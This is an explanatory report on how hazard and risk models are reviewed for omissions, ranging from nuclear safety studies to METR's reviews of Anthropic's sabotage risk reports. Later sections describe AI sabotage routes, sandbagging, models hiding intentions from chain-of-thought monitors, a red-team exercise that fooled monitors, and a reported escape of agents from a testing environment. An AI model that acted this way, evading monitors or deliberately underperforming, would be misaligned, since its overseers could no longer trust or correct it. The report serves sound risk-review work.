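Automating a hazard analysis gives an analyst with a stake in the result new ways to influence it. The analyst can choose the model, and models differ widely. When Tetteh and colleagues analyzed the same three systems with two models, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The analyst also writes the description that the model works from. When the researchers cut one description to 66 words, it no longer mentioned one of the system's components,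 and the analysis omitted the hazard expected for that component.

Language models also make it easier for a company to produce many hazard analyses and submit the one it likes best. A company can't easily do this with 20 HAZOPs held by people, because each takes a team of engineers many days, but Lee and colleagues' cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one cent. Tetteh and colleagues' tool logs every request to a model and the settings for each run, which would help an outsider notice discarded drafts, but only if the company hands over the whole log.

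### When the hazard is an AI system

Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyse itself. They had already written eight rules for operating this kind of tool, such as keeping a record of every request, and 21 rules for how it should write an analysis. They searched the tool's analysis of itself for keywords related to each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight operating rules and 18 of the writing rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three operating rules and 12 writing rules.

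Stronger models may well be better at this, but the test does not show that they can discover their own blind spots. The researchers' instructions to the models already contained the rules. The stronger models also wrote much longer analyses, which gave the keyword search more chances to find a match. A hazard that neither the researchers nor the models thought of could not have affected the score.

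Models from different developers can miss the same hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models from five developers on readings from safety sensors. The models were nearly perfect at detecting when one sensor exceeded its limit. But when several readings were high at once and each was still just within its limit, none of the models gave a warning, so having them check each other would not have helped.

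*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a weak AI checker can be valuable if it notices hazards that people overlook. A developer choosing a checker should therefore test which hazards it misses as well as how many.

An AI system analysing its own risks has further problems. Much of what it learned about AI comes from text written before it existed, so it may misjudge its own abilities. Its safeguards may stop it from describing an attack in enough detail to be useful. A system that deliberately underperformed in tests could also leave out scenarios that depend on the abilities it was hiding. Models may also unintentionally underestimate how much AI adds to a threat. In SaferAI's ransomware study, language models estimated a much smaller rise in risk than human experts did. People had already chosen the scenarios in that study, but a model that underestimates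 the risk from AI assistance may also propose fewer scenarios that involve it.

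## Do reviewers notice what a risk model leaves out?

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein removed half the named branches from a fault tree and asked people to make estimates from what remained. Most people made little allowance for the missing half. Reviewers of a risk model are in a similar position, because they usually start from a diagram or list that someone else made.

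### A car that will not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment that used a tree diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups each saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

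Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other". They attributed 14% to it and assigned most of the difference to the battery, fuel and engine branches.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became | Part of the missing share that moved |
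|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

A second study gave the same result. Pruning the tree distorted the share of failures that people assigned to each cause, and it also lowered their estimate of how often cars fail to start.

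The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That is a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students moved 16%. But the size of the difference is uncertain, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. The mechanics also still left more than half of the missing share on the visible branches.

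The experiment is good evidence that people don't correct for an omission unprompted. It is much weaker evidence that they couldn't find the omission if they looked, because the researchers did not ask anyone to name a missing cause. A mechanic might well have mentioned the starter motor if asked what the tree lacked.

### Why "other" stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The first is availability, the idea that branches on the page come to mind more easily than missing ones. The second is ambiguity. People may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by blaming the battery for a faulty starter. The third is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

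*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes a simpler explanation, in which people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little for what they know. In the car experiment, an equal share was one-seventh (14%) on the full tree and one-quarter (25%) on a pruned tree. That difference alone could raise the estimate for "other", even if nobody noticed that a branch was missing. The last column of the table may therefore exaggerate how much people noticed.

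Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The same paper describes five studies in which the effect was weaker among people who knew more, though leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that knowledgeable people allowed for more of the missing branches, but not all of them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of a related 2003 experiment, supported the influence of categories but found that it depended on context more than the researchers had expected.

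This complicates Kaplan and Garrick's idea of adding an "other" line to the table of scenarios. If people start by giving every line an equal probability, "other" starts at 25% in a model with three named scenarios and at 10% in a model with nine. An analyst could then make "other" smaller by splitting one scenario into several and asking the experts again.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

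The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had far more time and expertise than anyone in the car experiment, and an accident soon tested their conclusions.

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Nobody had attempted a risk model like it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to try it.

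Rasmussen's team circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version in October 1975 and praised it highly. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

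Critics objected to the substance of the study and to the team's handling of their comments on the draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the NRC's position at length. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, led them.

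### What the Lewis review caught

After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound but the results were much less certain than Rasmussen's team had said. The team had put an uncertainty factor of five on its estimate of the probability of a core melt. The reviewers were sure this factor was too small, but could not say by how much, or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

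Several of the faults that Lewis and colleagues found were structural. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. After reading critics' comments, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by this conclusion. Not long before, in 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. The reviewers also thought that the study dealt inadequately with failures that share a cause.

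Another weakness was that Rasmussen's team had analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more without estimating the extra uncertainty. One of the two had a device that automatically shut down pumps, which cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten. Many of the other reactors had no such device in 1975.

Lewis and colleagues had more trouble with scenarios that nobody had proposed. They accepted that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but said it mattered whether the analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They treated an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk, and no one had established one since 1975. Even so, some of them had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

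Others on the panel argued that reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, and that if the model lacked an important kind of accident, warning signs of it should have begun to appear. They concluded that unknown scenarios might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complicated as a nuclear plant. The panel also accepted an important claim by Rasmussen's team without checking it independently. The team had dropped a huge number of accident sequences as too improbable to matter and said that together they added little to the risk.

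The panel complained that it could hardly follow the calculations, which it called "inscrutable". This made omissions harder to find, because readers who can't trace a calculation can't tell what it covers. The panel also found that Rasmussen's team had evaded some good criticisms of the draft and failed to acknowledge others.

Rasmussen's team had smoothed out sudden jumps between categories of radioactive release by adding to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. Lewis's panel called this "plain wrong". The error slightly raised the estimated risk, and the panel observed that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. Critics who suspect that a model understates a risk will look hardest for errors that make the estimate too low, while its sponsors will look for errors that make it too high. A panel with mixed views gives some protection against both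 biases.

EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity companies, read the same study and came to a more reassuring conclusion. It said its own reviews had already covered essentially the same issues. It argued that the study's results were probably quite pessimistic, and that if they were optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. Its chairman told Congress that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the original study's executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC also told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study. But it supported wider use of the method, and the staff could still use the model to compare accident sequences.

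### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a reactor's steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped working. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

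Rasmussen's team and the Lewis group had both given this type of accident some attention. The team had identified small leaks, disturbances to normal operation and human error as important contributors to the risk. The Lewis group had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. So part of the failure lay with the people who used the model, and a more complete list of scenarios would not have corrected that part.

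The reviewers were less perceptive about how operators would behave. They noted that the model gave no credit for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done, and listed this among the main reasons the estimate might be too high. At Three Mile Island, the operators' improvisation made the accident worse. Slovic and colleagues say that poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the problem repeatedly. The Lewis group had found a real gap in the model, but in this accident it affected the risk in the opposite direction from the one they expected. One accident can't show whether improvisation helps or harms more on average, but the model needed to include both effects.

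In September 1977, two months after the Lewis group began work, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Operators at both plants cut back the emergency water, but those at Davis-Besse found the leak in time. Both plants had reactors from the same manufacturer, which had built neither of the reactors that Rasmussen's team analysed. Yet a year after the Davis-Besse incident, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any precursors of accidents missing from Rasmussen's study had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Their argument from experience was reasonable, but it depended on somebody recognising a near miss and comparing it with the model.

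### Peer review after the accident

The nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already promised to make effective peer review part of its own work on risk. When it published a draft successor to the Reactor Safety Study in 1989, covering five plants, it asked for a peer review because it planned to base policy on the results.

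Reviews of individual plants' models later became routine. Typically, a team of engineers from other plants and consultancies spends several days comparing a model with a standard published by two engineering societies. The standard's requirements include a systematic search for initiating events, a study of the plant's past incidents, and interviews with staff about events the analysts may have overlooked. The reviewers record where the model falls short, and the plant's owner has to respond.

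A standard makes some omissions much easier to see. A reviewer may not know what the maintenance staff would have said, but can see that nobody interviewed them. However, a model can meet every requirement and still lack a scenario, because even a systematic search can miss a danger that the people doing it didn't know about. Writing a standard also takes years of shared experience, which AI developers have had much less time to accumulate.

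### Red teams for the model

An ordinary reviewer reads a model and judges whether it is sound. A red team gets a more hostile task, which is to produce a serious scenario that the model lacks. (In AI development, "red-teaming" usually means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully. Here the target is the risk model.)

1. Recruit people who took no part in building the model, including some who know how the system works in practice.
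2. Give them a description of the system and the losses that matter, but hold back the list of scenarios.
3. Ask each person to write down, alone, the sequence of events they think would do the most damage.
4. Show them the model, and discard any sequence it already contains.
5. Have the team work out the remaining sequences in as much detail as the model's own.
6. Require the modellers to add each one or explain in writing why not, and let someone else judge the explanation.

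Two studies described earlier give indirect support for telling a team to find what a risk model leaves out. The STPA team at the fertiliser plant and MacGregor's "cold eyes" reviewers both did a fresh search instead of commenting on a finished document, and both found causes that earlier HAZOPs had missed. But both also used a different method of analysis from the HAZOPs, so neither study isolates the effect of the instruction.

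The modellers can resist most easily in the last step. They can call any scenario far-fetched, and a new one usually has less evidence than those already in the model. A company can also defeat the exercise at the start by giving the red team a narrow description of the system.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique, partly to make it easier for people with doubts to speak up. A team could adapt it to a risk model as follows:

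1. Tell everyone that two years have passed, and that an accident has done ten times as much damage as the model's worst scenario.
2. Give them ten minutes to write down privately what happened.
3. Read out one explanation from each person in turn until there are none left.
4. Check which explanations the model can represent, and investigate the rest.

In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces to this experiment the widely repeated claim that this kind of "prospective hindsight" makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the 30% refers to the number of reasons people gave, and a longer list may not include the one that matters. Collins calls the academic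 literature on premortems thin.

More direct tests have had mixed results. *Improving Planning* describes an experiment in which 52 US Army cadets, working in teams, planned and carried out six short field exercises. The teams used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and became less fixated on their plans, and they took no longer. This is better evidence than a list of reasons because it shows what happened when the cadets carried out their plans. But in a second experiment, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task using either a premortem or a method that asks for the worst case, and the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly. Much of the benefit may come from asking people to imagine a failure, whatever the wording of the question.

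*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that premortems made people less overconfident, but also more inclined to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Developers doing a premortem on their own AI system might therefore mostly list causes such as skilled criminals and careless customers, and leave out a launch they rushed or a warning they ignored. The team could easily correct for this with a second round of explanations in which the cause is one of its own decisions.

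### Looking for defeaters

In a safety case, evidence supports detailed claims, which support a general conclusion. A defeater is a reason why part of that argument could fail. The term comes from philosophy, where a defeater may contradict a conclusion or break its connection to the evidence.

Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could serve as evidence for the claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". A reviewer looking for defeaters would ask how that claim could be false, how the evidence for it could be wrong, and how the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

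An incident that fits none of the scenarios in an AI system's risk model would contradict the claim that the list of scenarios is complete. Experts' approval of the list would be weak evidence if they had seen only the list and not the combinations that the modellers rejected. The list might also be out of date if the developer has given the AI system access to customers' email since the experts approved it. The reviewer records each doubt and keeps it open until somebody answers it with evidence or changes the claim.

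The Lewis group used much the same reasoning on fires. The study claimed that fires contributed almost nothing to the risk, and Browns Ferry was a reason to doubt it. The objection was effective because the study had stated the claim. If a safety argument never says that its list of scenarios is complete, the reader has no obvious claim to object to, so a developer who wants an easier review can leave that statement out. A reviewer should therefore ask for it first.

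The case for the technique depends more on this kind of reasoning than on trials. A useful trial would give two groups of reviewers the same number of hours, ask only one group to search for defeaters, and count the real omissions each group found.

### SaferAI's test of a reviewer

SaferAI tested whether its own review process would catch errors. The researchers gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware model with twelve estimated probabilities. They had falsified three of the estimates and rewritten the reasoning to match.

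| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three in the right direction. Murray and colleagues concluded that the process "works as planned", at least for cyber risks.

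One person and three errors are too few to support that conclusion. A reviewer with a 37% chance of catching each error would catch all three about one time in 20. The researchers also warned the expert that the scenario might contain falsified values, which would make anyone look harder for errors. They published no responses to the nine genuine estimates. If the expert had objected to nine of the twelve estimates at random, there would have been a 38% chance that those nine included all three falsified ones. Two of the published comments are mild enough that similar remarks about genuine estimates would not be surprising.

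The more basic problem with using this result to judge completeness is that the expert could see every altered estimate. They could compare 25% with their own experience of how easily attackers collect files. If the researchers had deleted the step, or the whole attack, the expert would have had no figure to disagree with. The car experiment suggests that people could perform very differently at noticing omissions than at spotting wrong estimates.

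### A test with scenarios removed

A better test would start with an unpublished risk model whose main scenarios several experts agree are important. The researchers would secretly delete a whole scenario, one of the routes by which a step can succeed, and a link between two failures that share a cause. They would then correct the totals, numbering and cross-references to hide the deletions. Different reviewers would get different deletions, in case some are easier to spot. A few would get the intact model, to show how often people report a gap where the researchers made none.

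The deleted material should be hard to infer from what remains. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios include ransomware attacks on both small and large companies. If the researchers removed the attacks on large companies, reviewers could easily guess what was missing from the scenario about small ones. Espionage by the most capable states would be a fairer deletion, because no other scenario in the set suggests it.

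Eighty reviewers, in four groups of 20, would have the same number of hours and different instructions:

| Group | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Say whether the model is sound. |
| Warned | Something important may be missing. Find it. |
| List first | Write your own scenarios, then read the model and compare. |
| Red team | Build the most damaging scenario that the model does not contain. |

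Judges who did not know which group a reviewer was in would decide whether the reviewer had named the missing item specifically enough for a modeller to restore it. "Consider other attackers" would not count. With three deletions per reviewer, each group would have 60 opportunities to find one. If the ordinary reviewers found 12 deletions and the list-first group found 24, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The judges should also assess any other omissions that reviewers reported, because the original model will already have some real omissions.

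In this test, researchers can only delete scenarios that somebody has already thought of, and reviewers will probably be worse at noticing the absence of scenarios that nobody has thought of. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a model is complete, though a low one would still be strong evidence against relying on that kind of review.

An organisation could also secretly delete scenarios from risk models as a normal part of its reviews. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners stay alert and their managers can measure how much they miss. A reviewer who knew that any model might be missing a scenario would have less reason to trust whoever drew it. The organisation would have to tell reviewers about the deletions afterwards and make sure that nobody used the altered model for a decision.

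### What to show reviewers and what to ask them

Until someone runs such a test, instructions for reviewers have to be based on indirect evidence. Like analysts working with a language model's draft, reviewers should probably write their own list of scenarios before they see the risk model. They should then have to name specific omissions, because asking whether the model is "broadly complete" encourages them to say yes, and the percentage they give for "other" depends too much on how many categories the analyst has named.

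The material reviewers receive matters as much as the question they are asked. A reviewer who sees only SaferAI's nine scenarios can't see which of the 560 possible combinations were left out, whereas the full grid would show more than 500 blanks. Most of the blanks are there for good reasons, and if the modellers wrote the reason beside each one, a reviewer could look for bad reasons. Modellers could also list, with reasons, the branches they cut from a tree, the causes they judged not credible, and the sequences they dropped as too improbable, along with an estimate of those sequences' combined probability. With a record like this, Lewis and colleagues could have checked what was left out and why.

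Reviewers should also get a list of real incidents and near misses, including some from similar systems elsewhere, and try to place each one in the model. This takes little imagination. Someone who had tried this in 1978 with the Davis-Besse incident would have had to check whether the model had a branch for operators turning off equipment that is working properly.

Reviewers can turn Slovic and colleagues' list of what experts tend to overlook into questions about accidents that have no precedent. Could one event disable several safeguards that are supposed to be independent? Could damage build up too slowly for anyone to notice? How might people change their behaviour because of the safety measures? Slovic and colleagues illustrate the last with dams and levees, which make floods rarer, so more people build on the flood plain and the average yearly damage ends up higher than before. A model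 that counted only the floods prevented would leave this out, and checking every number in it would not reveal the omission.

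## What does outside review of AI risk models look like in practice?

Since 2021, outsiders have publicly reviewed several AI risk models and found mistakes, weak evidence and overconfident claims, many of which the modellers have corrected. There is much less sign that reviewers look for missing scenarios, and no major law on advanced AI yet requires an outsider to look for them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

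In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the question into six premises and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their own situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
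| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

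The product is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects their comments and Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Giving each of Carlsmith's premises a probability of about 96% would produce Soares's figure, and giving each about 8% would produce Thorstad's.

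This wide range, which makes the 5% figure look fragile, mostly reflects disagreement about parameters. The premises helped show where people disagreed, but not whether the chain itself was the right model.

### Does a chain of stages understate the risk?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate much too low. One of Soares's objections was to the model's structure, and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, raised a similar objection. A chain of premises suits an outcome that requires many things to go wrong. If catastrophe can happen in many ways, and avoiding it requires many things to go right, the chain may understate the risk.

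Part of the problem is that people avoid extreme answers, so adding stages lowers the product of their estimates. A reviewer who says 60% for each of six stages gets a product below 5%, but 22% if they say 60% for each of three broader stages.

A chain also gives no weight to any route that skips a stage. For example, premises about deployed systems could leave out a system that escapes during testing, unless the modeller defines deployment broadly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

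There are good replies to the objection. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier premises and each premise covers every route through its stage. Carlsmith also limited the model to power-seeking and acknowledged many other reasons to worry about AI, so the 5% was not meant to cover all of them.

The opposite framing biases the estimate the other way. Suppose safety needs six things to go right and a reviewer gives each a 90% chance. The probability of safety is then 53%, which implies a 47% risk of catastrophe. A modeller could ask the same people to estimate both the chain leading to catastrophe and the chain leading to safety. If the two probabilities did not add up to roughly 100%, the framing would have influenced at least one of the answers.

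### A growth curve that hides its starting point

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, came with a simulation to forecast when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. The simulation projects the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. One of its growth curves is superexponential, meaning each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

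titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this curve at length. The pseudonymous critic argued that it had little justification, and that it made the forecast insensitive to how capable AI was at the start. An invented example shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, and the target is a task that would take a person 1,000 hours.

| Longest task at the start | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes five months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
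|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 minute | 16 | 80 months | 41 months |
| 1 second | 22 | 110 months | 45 months |

With the superexponential curve, an AI system limited to one-second tasks reaches the target only a year after one that can already do hour-long tasks. An infinite number of doublings would take just 50 months. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on the measurement it appears to start from.

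Lifland, one of the simulation's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. The authors agreed to fix several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 reward. They did not accept the main conclusion, and still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated simulation addressed some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. The critique was about the reasons for the date, which could still be right even if those reasons were poor.

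Publishing the code made this review possible, but access to the code was not enough to reveal all the model's faults. The blogger who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* had already run the simulation and switched off the superexponential curve because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was and several other faults that titotal found.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

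Developers' own risk reports are harder to check, because much of the evidence is secret. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

The report covers nine routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research, plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt the data that trains its successors.

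METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report over about two months. It read the unredacted draft, an internal review by Anthropic staff, and samples of test data. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The most useful correction came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training that penalises such signs may teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which no outsider could have discovered from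 the published text. It then revised parts of the report.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many of the earlier issues Anthropic fixed. The main remaining disagreement was about motives. METR thought Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, could act on bad motives out of something like instinct, without ever writing them down.

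METR also compared the public and private versions and judged the redactions reasonable. But it could not directly verify Anthropic's secret estimates of how much computing power went into each model. Those estimates were part of the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

The review contains very little about completeness. One table row covers the claim that low risk on each of the nine routes means low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with this claim and rated the reasoning as sufficient, but did not describe any search for a tenth route. It did suggest a gap within two of the routes, because Anthropic had focused more on whether a model could spoil particular experiments than on whether it could steer researchers towards the wrong questions.

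### The 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, listed eight routes. It dropped one from the previous report, leaks by a model that damage its developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again rates the claim that the routes together cover the whole risk as sufficient, and raises no issue about the change. There may have been a good reason for dropping the route, but reviewers checking completeness should ask about this kind of edit.

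The review did find two other structural problems. Three of the eight routes relied on the same assessment of whether the model had harmful goals, and METR suspected that the model could tell that the situations in that assessment were artificial. If so, the argument would be weaker on all three routes. Anthropic had also left out the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If that assumption were false, the model might have better opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards.

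Anthropic received a draft of the review on 25 February and sent back a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but kept the missing assumption and the reliance on a single assessment.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "less than 50%", which could mean 1% or 49%. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with each. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly said so.

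Two of METR's objections were about the structure of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would come first. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR withdrew a significant issue because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. Both structural objections remained. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its agreement was based on evidence from outside the report: its own tests, and months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

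METR has since tried starting from its own questions instead of the developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running a small group of agents without anyone's knowledge, but could not have hidden a large group from an active investigation.

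As part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A current model has to reason in writing, so it would find doing the same much harder. The exercise still covered only one family of risks, but METR chose the questions.

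### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only 18 months earlier. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

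BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, drew up its safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ served as independent adviser, so the safety case nominally had outside review. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly.

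Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search hard for hazards, so the safety case became an exercise in producing documents and could fail without anyone falsifying a number. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the judgement that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

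METR's agreement with Anthropic also relied partly on a good record in service, though only over weeks or months. The important difference is that METR told readers how much weight it put on that record and kept looking for faults in the argument. But a company that felt sure its model was safe could easily treat "no incidents so far" as the whole case.

### Can a review resist a developer's stake?

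The reviews above gave the people under review very different amounts of control.

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer examined | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Carlsmith's model | Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer | The whole argument | Carlsmith, with the reviewers' permission |
| titotal on *AI 2027* | titotal | The published forecast and code | titotal |
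| METR on Anthropic's 2026 reports | Anthropic | Anthropic's argument and its answers to questions | Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR, with companies that agreed to take part | METR's own questions about AI agents | METR, but companies approved the release of private evidence |

The most familiar problem is that a paid reviewer who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. METR's donor funding gives it some protection, but it still depends on developers for access, and a developer can invite another reviewer next time. Open Philanthropy avoided part of this problem by commissioning reviewers who disagreed strongly with its analyst and with one another.

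The limits on scope may matter more for completeness. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and said that it lacked expertise in those weapons. In August Anthropic disclosed a serious problem in that area. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. A reviewer whose scope excluded the area had no chance of finding the gap, though it is impossible to know whether a broader review would have found it.

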